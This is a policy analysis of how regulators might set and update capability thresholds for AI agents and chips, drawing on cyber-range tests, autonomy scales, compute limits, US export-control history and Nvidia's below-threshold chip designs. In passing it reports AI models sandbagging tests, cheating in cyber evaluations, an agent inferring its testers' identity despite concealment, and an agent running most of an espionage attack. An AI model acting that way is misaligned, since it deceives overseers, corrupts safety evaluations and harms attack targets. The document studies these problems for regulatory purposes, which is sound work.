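A test of this kind measures the danger much more directly than training compute or a benchmark score does. A regulator can also have the result in time. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published its safety documentation for the model on 17 November. Running the test costs little compared with building it. Its main weakness is that it gives only a pass or a fail, not a score. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than its earlier range, The Last Ones, but can't quantify the difference. The first models to pass also did so the first time AISI used the range, so a regulator would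 need to have the next test ready before it starts using the current one.

The pass mark matters as well. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI reported, in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it got through 22 of the 32 steps. A rule that required success in most attempts would have left it in the lower tier. An attacker can try again, though, and at 30% per attempt the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is

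1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

A tier should probably count an agent as capable of an attack if it succeeds once, provided a defender is unlikely to notice the attack. The agent's success rate per attempt is more relevant for tasks where the first failure alerts the target.

### Help to a human attacker

Some harms need a person in the loop, at least for now. A biological weapon needs someone in a laboratory, and no agent can complete that task inside a simulation. Testers can instead measure uplift, the help that an agent gives to a human:

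uplift = P(success with the agent) − P(success without it)

The ideal design is a randomised trial in which one group of volunteers works with the agent and another works without it. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they assign a harmless task that needs similar skills. AISI has developed a cheaper method for estimating how models could assist in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

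Trials of this kind need many people when success is rare. To detect a rise from 10% to 20% at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, a researcher needs about 200 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, which is also a doubling, takes about 2,300 per group. Success rates for the most serious harms are presumably low, and a new model may be out of date before the trial ends.

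The measured uplift also depends on what the second group may use. If 10% of volunteers succeed with a search engine, 25% with the best open-weight model and 30% with a new closed agent, the agent's uplift is 20 points over the search engine and 5 points over the open-weight model. The comparison with the open-weight model is the relevant one for a tier meant to keep a capability from hostile users, because they can download that model anyway.

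The human's role in cyberattacks is already shrinking. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage against about 30 targets. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) notes that the agent carried out 80–90% of the attack on its own. If the human supplies only a goal and a budget, uplift nearly equals the agent's own success rate, which a cyber range can measure at far lower cost.

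### Affordances and autonomy

Affordances are the easiest parameter for an operator to report, because a company knows, or can find out, which tools, passwords and budget it has given an agent. It has to update the inventory whenever something changes, and the inventory may still understate what the agent can reach. An agent with a terminal can build a tool that nobody gave it, as the Astra models did. AISI put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a closed test environment and tried to hide its location, but the agent still identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its staff.

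An inventory doesn't show how often a person checks the work. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to act without user involvement. They treat it as the developer's choice, separate from what the agent is capable of, and divide it into five levels by the role left to the user:

1. **Operator.** The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
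2. **Collaborator.** Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences.
4. **Approver.** The agent asks the user only for permission in specified situations, such as risky ones.
5. **Observer.** The agent acts alone, and the user can only monitor it.

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency. Agency is the capacity to form and carry out intentions, and it depends partly on an agent's tools. A program that runs calculations in the background all day has high autonomy but little agency, because its only tool is a calculator. A very capable agent with dozens of tools can have low autonomy if it must ask for approval before every step. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue autonomy certificates, so that other developers know how an agent will behave.

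Autonomy levels are useful for limiting accidents. An agent that misreads an instruction to delete a hospital's records does less damage if someone has to approve deletions and reads the requests. A user who approves two hundred requests a day without reading them has in effect turned a level 4 agent into a level 5 one, even though its design hasn't changed. Autonomy levels protect much less against misuse, because an attacker who controls the software around the model will run it at level 5, whatever level the developer certified.

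### Scoring agency and risk directly

Two proposals try to turn such properties into a score. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring agency inside the model. They define it by three traits: how rigidly the system keeps its preferences, how far it proceeds without human input, and how persistently it pursues a goal after setbacks. To measure persistence, for example, a developer would record the model's internal activity in scenarios that involve more or less of the trait, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to find the direction in which the activity differs. The strength of the activity in that direction is the score. The developer can also push the activity along the same direction while the model runs:

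new activity = old activity + α × v

where v is the direction for the trait and α sets how hard to push. Each trait gets a slider from −1 to 1. A regulator could then cap agency in hospitals or power grids, or set an absolute ceiling for all systems.

If the probes worked, this would be an attractive parameter, because a model's internal activity would be harder to fake than its answers. But Boddy and Joseph accept that the idea still needs testing. Their main precedent is a study that found and adjusted a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and social status. It is an open question whether persistence corresponds to an equally clear direction in a model's internal activity, and whether that direction could be compared between two companies' models. The measurement also requires access to the model's internals. Only the developer, or someone the developer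 lets in, can measure a closed model. Anyone can measure an open-weight model, but anyone can also undo an adjustment to its persistence. Customers also pay for persistence, because an agent that stops at the first error message isn't much use.

The ARC framework of Liu and colleagues looks only at the agent's set-up. An organisation scores its agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, action authority, system reach, reversibility, persistence of memory and the sensitivity of its data. The scores lead to three tiers:

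- Tier 1 (low) if every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- Tier 2 (medium) if the highest score is 2, or if the average is at least 1.5.
- Tier 3 (high) if any dimension scores 3, or if the agent is at level 5 on the autonomy scale of Feng and colleagues.

In practice, the average never affects the tier, because it can reach 1.5 only if some dimension has scored 2 or 3, and that score already determines the tier. ARC therefore assigns the tier of the worst dimension, with an adjustment for autonomy. Liu and colleagues chose this cautious approach so that low scores elsewhere can't mask one serious risk.

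Placing an agent in the top tier for a single score of 3 also makes that tier very easy to enter. Long-term memory alone scores 3, so an assistant that answers questions about the staff handbook and remembers them a month later would be in the same tier as an agent with the administrator's password. The risk of misclassification grows with the number of dimensions. If an assessor has a 5% chance of wrongly giving a 3 on any given dimension, and the errors are independent, an agent that deserves no 3s on the twelve dimensions has a 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46% chance of being placed in the top tier.

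None of the twelve dimensions measures skill, so an agent running on GPT-6.2 Astra gets the same score as one running on a weak 2024 model with the same tools and permissions. That may be acceptable for ordinary office accidents, where an unskilled agent can do as much harm as a skilled one, but skill is the main variable in deliberate attacks. ARC and the agency sliders could describe how an operator has deployed an agent, but a tier for dangerous capabilities would still need a separate measure of what the agent can do.

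### Developers' own thresholds

The largest AI companies already use capability tiers in their safety frameworks, which commit them to stronger protections when a model becomes dangerous enough. They mostly define the thresholds in words rather than numbers.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model is High for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws, from minor to severe, in many hardened critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish "given only a high level desired goal", which requires autonomy as well as skill.

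The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set one threshold at the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. That version had no formal threshold for cyberattacks and listed them only as an area to investigate. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version, a model reached the cyberattack level if it gave attackers enough help to increase expected harm on a severe scale. DeepMind runs early-warning tests so that it can respond before a model reaches a critical capability level.

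These thresholds use different parameters for similar dangers. OpenAI's is based on what the model can do by itself. DeepMind's is based on how much harm would follow, so an assessor also has to estimate who would use the model and against whom, information that GAO found missing from the 1995 computer study. GPT-6.2 Astra is in OpenAI's top cyber tier, but under the wording Anthropic used in May 2025, it would not have been in any cyber tier.

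### Whether two assessors would agree

Even within one framework, assessors have to interpret words such as "hardened", "novel" and "many". Zero Energy followed standard security practice, but nobody was monitoring it. An assessor could fairly call it "hardened", which would count towards Critical, or only "reasonably hardened", which would suggest High. AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's Critical rating. An assessor who had seen only Irregular's results, with no Elite challenges solved and a 39% success rate on the Hard ones, might well have been less sure.

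Assessors can also differ over the burden of proof. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that preliminary tests meant it could not rule out the Critical level, and it began to strengthen its safeguards. An assessor who waits for a demonstrated attack will place the same model lower until the tests are complete. Assessors need many failed runs to rule out a capability. If a model fails all twelve independent runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%.

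A numerical threshold prevents disputes over wording, but assessors can still get different results by chance. Suppose a rule puts an agent in the higher tier if it solves a range in at least half of twelve runs. Two assessors running this test would disagree about 47% of the time if the agent's true success rate is 50%, but would almost always agree if it is 90%. Independent assessors would therefore probably agree on the tiers of today's strongest and weakest agents and disagree mainly about agents near a threshold. More runs would help, and they are affordable at $168 each.

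All of this assumes that the assessors run the same test, and two competent teams normally wouldn't.

### Elicitation and test conditions

Elicitation is the effort testers make to get the best performance from a system. It includes the instructions, surrounding software, tools, number of attempts and running budget. The consultancy Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished the attack. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that cheap additional software then closed the gap between the models. A regulatory threshold set between first and second place would therefore have measured the quality of the surrounding software as much as the model.

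Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk", and that evaluators should measure the whole system of model, software, tools and autonomy. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government and uses the findings to argue for more spending on them, but its conclusion fits what other testers have found. METR, for example, chooses the surrounding software for each model after trying it on a small set of practice tasks, and makes changes if the model fails for spurious reasons.

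An agent's running budget has a similar effect. AISI found that raising the usual limits on an agent's computing changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast the field appears to be advancing. Its estimate that cyber horizons double every 4.7 months applied to runs of at most 2.5 million tokens, but it let some models use up to 100 million on The Last Ones. AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

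Suppose a bigger budget raises the invented agent's success on four-hour tasks from 50% to 80%, and the curve keeps the same slope. Then 1 / (1 + 4/h) = 0.8, so the agent's horizon, h, rises from four hours to 16, although the model is the same. If horizons double about every four months, as Mozilla estimates for open-weight models, the bigger budget has the same effect as about eight months of progress.

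The agent's behaviour can also distort a result. A model might deliberately do badly in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has run a contest between ten detection methods. Models also cheat by finding ways to pass without doing the task. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and METR has several people review suspicious runs before it finalises a score. Two assessors who handle cheating differently can get different scores from the same recorded runs.

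A tier definition must therefore specify not only a test and a pass mark but also the model version, whether its safeguards are on, the surrounding software and tools, the agent's initial access, the token and time limits, the number of runs, and how cheating is treated. The safeguard setting depends on the tier's purpose. A duty to protect a model's weights from theft should depend on results with the safeguards off, because a thief can remove them. For a duty on an ordinary operator, results with the safeguards on are closer to what will happen.

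Fixed test conditions make results comparable, but attackers can spend more than the test allows and use better software than the regulator chose. Regulators could therefore let evidence from outside the standard test move an agent to a higher tier but never to a lower one. If an agent fails to get through a network in the standard test and a second team then gets it through with a larger budget, anyone can check that result by repeating the run. A third team's failure would not cancel it, because that team might not have tried hard enough.

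## Why thresholds go out of date

A threshold that sorts agents well when a regulator adopts it can sort them badly two years later, even if the rule hasn't changed. Thresholds go out of date in two ways, which require opposite corrections.

As ordinary products improve, they may rise above a fixed threshold, and officials then spend their time on items that no one is worried about. Raising the threshold corrects this. A threshold can also become too high, because a dangerous capability may come to require less of whatever the rule measures. For example, if a programmer finds a faster method, a weapons calculation that once needed a supercomputer may run on a workstation that the rule doesn't cover. In that case, the threshold needs to be lowered.

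A single threshold can cover ordinary products and miss dangerous ones at the same time. A regulator who raises it to free the ordinary products from control also frees more of the dangerous ones.

### The US computer threshold, 1993 to 2002

Between 1993 and January 2002, US presidents revised the export threshold for computers seven times, mostly in the last two of those years. GAO put the total increase at nearly a thousandfold, which implies a starting point of about 200 MTOPS and a doubling roughly every ten months.

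The threshold had to rise substantially because, by McLoughlin and Fergusson's figures, most new desktop computers in 2004 would have exceeded the 1993 level at least thirtyfold.

The last step is harder to justify in this way. In January 2002 the president announced that the threshold for exports to countries such as China, India and Russia would rise from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. Even the old threshold was about seven times the speed of a fast desktop computer two years later. The government based its case on servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, which came close to 190,000 MTOPS. In his report to Congress, the president predicted that these servers would be widely available in early 2002 and named ten companies that would produce them.

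GAO contacted all ten companies. As of May 2002, only Unisys was making such a server. The other nine, including IBM, Dell and Hitachi, either would not introduce one that year or had no plans to, because there was too little software and the market was too small. A market research firm had no record of any shipments in the first quarter.

The forecast came from the industry that wanted a higher threshold. A trade group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, had asked for one in August 2001. Industry representatives told the Defense Department that these servers would soon flood the market, and that foreign competitors would capture it if the threshold stayed the same. Commerce officials looked at the manufacturers' websites but did not carry out a foreign availability assessment, the standard procedure for finding out whether buyers can get a comparable product elsewhere. They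 told GAO that industry had already made its case informally and that the department lacked the resources for such assessments.

Waiting would have done little harm. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15 of them. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such machines to China, Russia or India that year. If a licence requirement proves unnecessary, a government can always lift it later, but it can't recall computers that it allowed to be exported too early.

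US law also required the president to assess the military uses of computers between the old and new thresholds and how those uses would affect national security, but the president's report had little on either. Defense Department data showed that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the department's military computing needs. A 2001 government study had concluded that computers with an effective performance of just 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. But the officials who prepared the report said they had based the new threshold on the market and on what they thought they could control, and they had hardly considered whether it would be too high.

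The Commerce Department rejected the criticism and said it had analysed the world market. GAO asked for documentation of that analysis and received none. The State Department conceded several shortcomings but still thought the conclusion was right, because buyers could link smaller computers together. The forecast may also have been wrong only about the timing, as some of the companies planned to introduce the servers in 2003 or later.

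### Forgotten thresholds and late updates

As officials raised the main threshold, they forgot to update some of the smaller ones in the same regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security found these in 2006, when it had to revise figures in about twenty places to fit its new formula for computer performance.

One rule required the government to notify Congress 30 days before it licensed certain exports to the military, police or intelligence services of countries on its terrorism list. Computers of 500 MTOPS or less were exempt. The exemption made sense while national security controls on computers began at 260 MTOPS. In 1998 that threshold rose to 2,000 MTOPS, so no controlled computer was slow enough to qualify. The exemption stayed in the regulations for eight more years because officials had, in the bureau's words, "repeatedly overlooked" it.

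This mistake did no harm because the exemption covered nothing, but another old figure still had an effect. The anti-terrorism controls on computers started at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386, a processor from the 1980s. By 2006 that was roughly one thirty-thousandth of the main threshold, and practically every computer on sale exceeded it. The bureau converted the figure to the new unit and kept it. A government may well want to license every computer bound for a state that sponsors terrorism, but in that case "any computer" would be clearer than a threshold that excludes almost none.

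Even the main threshold could be updated late. The Wassenaar members agreed to raise it in December 2009, but the US president did not send Congress the required report justifying the increase until February 2011, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The law then requires a 60-day wait, which brings the delay to about sixteen months. At the average pace of 1993 to 2002, the threshold would have roughly tripled in that time.

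Longer reviews did not necessarily produce better evidence. After raising the threshold in 2002, the government left it alone for four years and spent about two of them on a review, which led to the new formula and a threshold of 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT). GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006) reports that the agencies had collected a great deal of data but could not document why they had chosen 0.75 WT over the alternatives. They had judged what was available abroad from a public list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which is based on self-reported figures. The Commerce and Defense Departments replied that the list matched Defense's own test data, but they couldn't show how many systems they had compared. Under the new threshold, 28 of the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed with extensive conditions since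 2002 would no longer need a licence.

Agencies update thresholds late or rely on industry because manufacturers know what they will sell next year and officials mostly don't. Gathering its own evidence tends to make an agency late, so an agency that wants to be on time depends on the companies. Those companies have a strong incentive to report that a threshold has become too low, and none to report that it has become too high.

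### Training compute

The EU AI Act's threshold for general-purpose models, 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, is decaying in both ways at once.

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated to be at or above the threshold, and another 22 that it could not rule out. The largest, xAI's Grok-3, took about 46 times as much compute as the smallest. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models at or above the threshold by the end of 2028. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, which dates from 2023, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

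The people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for these models assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. In mid-2025, the threshold still covered roughly as many companies as they had expected, because the 33 models came from 12 developers, some of which may not offer their models in the EU.

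Whether a hundred models would be too many depends on the threshold's purpose. If it is meant to single out the few most advanced models, it will cover too many. If it is meant to cover every model with certain dangerous abilities, and a hundred models have them, all hundred belong in the tier, so a long list of regulated models doesn't by itself show that the threshold is out of date.

Meanwhile, developers have learned to get more capability from the same compute, and some models below the threshold perform like models above it. Epoch AI sometimes estimates undisclosed training compute from benchmark scores, and it has checked this method on models whose compute it knew. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored like a model trained on 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP but was trained on only 7.9 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek-v2 scored like a model trained on more than four times its actual compute.

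These estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, in either direction, so a gap as small as Qwen's could be noise. But Epoch AI expects the method to overestimate the compute of newer models because of algorithmic progress, so it didn't use it for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. The law firm Quinn Emanuel doubts that training compute is a suitable measure for a case like DeepSeek, which reportedly built its model with limited access to computing power.

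A simple model shows how quickly this matters. Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. If the capability needs C₀ today, then after t years it needs

C(t) = C₀ / 3ᵗ

It needs a tenth of the original compute when 3ᵗ = 10, so

t = log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

The training compute needed for a given capability would fall tenfold in 3.3 years if it halved each year, and in 1.4 years if it fell fivefold each year. If it fell threefold each year, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP at the end of 2026, and the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would be 27 times too high to catch it.

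Computing power spent while a model runs shortens the time further. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, which gets better results from the same weights. Epoch AI didn't try to infer the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their scores, because the extra computing at run time breaks the usual relationship between training compute and scores. If letting a model run longer helps as much as tripling its training compute, a developer who does so needs only a third of the original training compute from the start, and the wait until a tenth is enough falls from 25 months to 13.

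This problem is worse for agents, because an operator can increase an agent's running budget after a regulator has placed its model below the threshold.

### Test results as thresholds

Gains in efficiency have less effect on a threshold based on what an agent can do, because an agent that breaks into the test network meets it however little compute its developer used. The test conditions can still go out of date. If a regulator fixes the tools and token budget at 2026 levels, the test will understate what an attacker can get from the same model in 2028, with better tools and cheaper computing. The test network can age too, since companies improve their defences and an attack that works on a 2026 network may fail on theirs.

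Ordinary agents can also rise above such a threshold very fast. A tier might start at a 50% time horizon of two hours when a typical office agent manages 15 minutes. If horizons double every four months, the typical agent enters the tier a year later. The US computer threshold doubled about every ten months over its busiest period, and officials struggled to keep up with that pace.

As with training compute, growth of this kind doesn't show that the threshold is wrong. If an agent with a two-hour horizon can do serious damage with a company's passwords, it can still do so when every office has such an agent. Better defences, or evidence that the original estimate of the danger was too high, would be reasons to raise the threshold.

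### A threshold that rises with open models

In January 2025 the United States tried to build updating into the rule itself. The AI Diffusion Rule controlled chips and closed models, and included the export control entry for model weights that the government later abandoned. The entry started at 10²⁶ operations of training compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that controls below that level would not work because those models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers. Government experts also expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

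A note in the entry raised the threshold as open-weight models improved. It exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than someone would need to train a model as capable as the best published one, judged on a combination of widely used benchmarks. In effect, a licence requirement applied from

T = max(10²⁶, C_open)

where C_open is the training compute needed to match the best open-weight model. If a company published a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, the threshold would rise to 3 × 10²⁶. The bureau argued that nobody would have a reason to divert a closed model when a better one was free to download.

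Exporters could classify their own models using official guidance, rely on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask the bureau to decide. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) recommended the last option to anyone who found the comparison very difficult.

The comparison was awkward partly because the note used operations as a proxy for capability. Suppose an efficient developer publishes a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations that is slightly better than a closed model trained with 4 × 10²⁶. Anyone can now download the better model, but C_open is at most 5 × 10²⁵, so the threshold stays at 10²⁶ and the closed model still needs a licence. The bureau's explanation of the rule refers to exempting closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, and under that description the closed model would have been exempt.

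The threshold also could not fall. If efficiency tripled each year, then by January 2027 a developer could use about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ in January 2025, and could export the new model without a licence. The bureau said it would consider better measures of capability if they appeared, but the automatic adjustment could only correct a threshold that covered too many models.

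Developers never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Its compliance date was 15 May 2025, but according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told enforcement officials not to enforce it. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which notes that the rule "has never been enforced". There is therefore no evidence about how a floating threshold works in practice.

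Raschka's estimate of the open-weight lag suggests that the control would cover little today. On that index, the best open-weight model scores higher than every publicly available closed model released before September 2026. If the exemption had followed capability, as the bureau seems to have intended, all of those closed models would now be exempt.

### Methods of updating

A regulator can leave a threshold fixed, index it to a trend, define it relative to the leading models, or review it at set intervals. In a hypothetical case that shows how far these methods diverge, the threshold starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and the largest training runs grow fourfold each year.

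| Method | Threshold after two years |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 10²⁵ |
| Indexed to efficiency, to keep catching the same capability | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Relative to the largest models, to keep catching the leaders | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Reviewed every year | Whatever the last review decided |

After only two years, a threshold that follows the capability and one that follows the leaders differ by a factor of 144. Officials have to choose which to follow before they can update the threshold, so updating it is not a neutral technical task.

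Fixed thresholds are easy to apply, and a developer can tell before training whether a model will be covered. But they can go out of date without anyone noticing. Epoch AI concludes that regulators who use training compute thresholds must either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would keep the workload manageable, but it would also exempt models with the capabilities that justified the original threshold.

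**Indexed thresholds** change without a new decision. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, an approved data-centre company could hold chips with a combined TPP of 633 million in a given country in early 2025, and this limit was scheduled to rise eightfold in steps, to 5.06 billion in 2027. The bureau had forecast how quickly the largest training clusters would grow, and aimed to keep these companies about twelve months behind those clusters.

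Such a schedule lets companies plan, but its accuracy depends on its forecast. If a regulator cuts a threshold to a third each year while the compute requirement falls to a fifth, the threshold is nearly three times too high after two years and almost eight times too high after four. The bureau set no allowances beyond 2027 and left later years to annual reviews.

**Relative thresholds** cover, for example, the five most capable models. The EU AI Act contains a similar idea. As the code points out, the Act defines systemic risk mainly by capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A relative threshold keeps the tier small enough for a small agency to supervise, and it needs no forecast. But a model doesn't become safer when five better ones come out. If the ten best models can all break into a company network, a top-five rule exempts half of them. Developers also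 can't be sure of their duties before training, because those duties depend on what competitors release.

A relative threshold suits duties that address unknown risks, such as extra testing of models more capable than any before them. Security duties are a poor fit, because a thief who steals the sixth-best model can still use it to attack a network.

**Reviewed thresholds** let officials weigh new evidence, including evidence that the parameter itself no longer works. Quinn Emanuel notes that the European Commission must by law update the thresholds for systemic risk. The American record shows how a review can fail even when the law requires one and lists the questions it must answer. Delay alone can leave a threshold badly out of date. If officials review a threshold every year and then take sixteen months to change it, as they did after 2009, the evidence behind it can be 28 months old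 by the time a replacement takes effect. If the compute needed for the capability falls threefold each year, it will have fallen about thirteenfold by then.

Combining an index with reviews can partly offset the weaknesses of each. The threshold could change on a published schedule unless officials decide otherwise, so a missed review would not freeze it. Each review would correct the forecast behind the schedule. Reviewers would still need evidence from outside the companies they regulate, such as their own tests of how much compute open-weight models now need to reach a given capability.

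Whether a threshold should rise when a stronger open-weight model appears depends on the purpose of its tier. A threshold meant to keep a capability from hostile users should rise with the new model, while one meant to make operators careful should stay the same.

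## Products designed to stay below a threshold

A threshold can fail in its first month if manufacturers redesign their products to fall just below it, which is legal. Nvidia did this with its AI chips from late 2022, and American officials spent more than three years responding.

Smuggling and false declaration are illegal, unlike designing a product to stay below a threshold. A smuggler ships a chip that needs a licence without getting one, and an exporter who makes a false declaration misstates what the chip can do. False declaration is easy to attempt when a company designs a chip and pays a factory abroad to make it. As CSET explains, these factories can't screen a design file for Total Processing Performance (TPP) or performance density, so they mostly rely on what the customer tells them. Since October 2023 they have had to investigate further if a design will have more than 50 billion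 transistors and high-bandwidth memory.

A buyer can also break the law with a chip that the seller exported legally. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* says that the Chinese company Tencent put Nvidia's H20 chips in a facility used to train a large model, very likely in breach of separate controls on supercomputers.

Inspections and penalties help against all of these, but officials can stop evasion by design only by changing the rule.

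### The 2022 rule and the A800

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added an entry for AI chips to its control list. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it met two conditions: its peak performance, the quantity BIS later named TPP, was at least 4,800, and its connections to other chips could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. BIS did not count the connection between a chip and its working memory. The second condition made sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow connections leave chips idle.

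Nvidia's best-selling AI chip at the time, the A100, met both conditions. By November the company had a version for China, the A800, with its connection speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The rule covered any chip that was "programmable to have" the higher speed, so a software limit that customers could remove would not have been enough. Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", according to The Express Tribune. Nvidia later modified its newer H100 in a similar way to make the H800.

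The computing power of the two chips shows why the change worked. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and so does the A800:

TPP = 312 × 16 = 4,992

Goujon and Kleinhans (2023), in *All In*, give the area of the A100's silicon as 826 square millimetres, so

performance density = 4,992 / 826 ≈ 6.04

| | A100 | A800 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection speed (GB/s) | 600 | 400 | 600 |
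| TPP | 4,992 | 4,992 | 4,800 |
| Performance density | 6.04 | 6.04 | 5.92 |
| October 2022: connection speed **and** TPP | Licence | No licence | |
| October 2023: TPP of 4,800, **or** TPP of 1,600 with density | Licence | Licence | |

The 2022 rule separated two chips with the same computing power because it joined its conditions with "and". A designer who wants to escape such a rule has to fail only one condition, and will choose the one that costs least. If conditions are joined with "or", the designer has to fail all of them. Where a and b are the costs of getting below two thresholds,

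cost of escaping "A and B" = the smaller of a and b

cost of escaping "A or B" = at least the larger of a and b

Officials often limit a rule to products that meet every one of several conditions, so that it catches fewer harmless products. Each condition they add also gives designers another way to avoid the rule.

Losing a third of the connection speed mattered little to customers. The research newsletter SemiAnalysis reported that the A800 and H800 kept "near identical performance in actual AI applications", and that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China (Patel, Xie and colleagues, *Wafer Wars*, 2023). Skilled customers could also make up for some of the loss. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software that let the chips exchange data while calculating.

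### The 2023 rule and the H20

BIS closed this gap after a year. BIS (2023) said it had learned that chips outside the rule could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the condition on connection speed, kept the TPP threshold of 4,800, and added an alternative test that combines a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 5.92, which Goujon and Kleinhans note is just below the A100's density. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) described the density test as "designed to preempt future workarounds", mainly buying many small chips instead of a few large ones.

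Nvidia reportedly found a way around the new rule, which experts had expected to hold. Goujon and Kleinhans had read the rule as a message to chip companies not to bother designing anything powerful for China. In late October, Patel and colleagues wrote in their newsletter that Nvidia "has no way to really game these rules", even with an entirely new design. Sixteen days later, the same newsletter reported that Nvidia had designed chips that got around the rules and already had samples (Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*).

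The most important of the new chips was the H20. It used the same large piece of silicon as the H100, but with far less computing power. Wccftech gave its speed as 296 trillion 16-bit operations per second using a shortcut called sparsity, which skips some of the zeros in a calculation and doubles the advertised figure. BIS doesn't count the shortcut, so the relevant speed is 148 trillion:

TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

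The H20's silicon measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9. Its TPP and density are both far below the main thresholds, but Nvidia seems to have been aiming to stay below a lower band in the 2023 rule, which covered somewhat weaker data-centre chips. Exporters could send chips in this band to China only after notifying BIS and waiting up to 25 days for a decision. A chip entered the band at a TPP of 2,400 if its density was at least 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 if its density was at least 3.2. The H20 was 1.3% below the first TPP figure and about 9% below the second density figure, so Nvidia didn't have to notify BIS.

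The lower band apparently led Nvidia to give up half the computing power that the main thresholds allowed. With only the main thresholds, it could have sold a version of the H100 with a TPP of 4,799, twice that of the H20. The H100 version's density on the same silicon would have been 5.90, also just low enough. The lower band required only notice, but giving notice carried a risk, since the government could refuse the sale or tighten the thresholds once it saw what companies were building.

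But neither TPP nor density measures how fast a chip can read its memory, and here the H20 was better than the H100. Memory speed matters most when people use a finished model, which is called inference. To produce each token for a single user, a chip has to read practically the whole model from memory. The maximum speed is therefore roughly

tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth / size of the model

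A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, enough to generate about 57 tokens per second, while the H100 reads 3,350, enough for about 48. At 57 tokens per second, the H20 performs about 8 trillion operations per second, less than 3% of its capacity even after the cut. Nvidia had removed computing power that this kind of token generation hardly uses.

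This rough estimate puts the H20 19% ahead, close to the advantage of over 20% that Patel and colleagues reported for language models. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* gives a similar figure and adds that the delay between tokens was 25% shorter when the chip served few users at once. When there are many users, a chip reads the model once for all of them and does much more arithmetic per reading, so the H100's computing power matters more.

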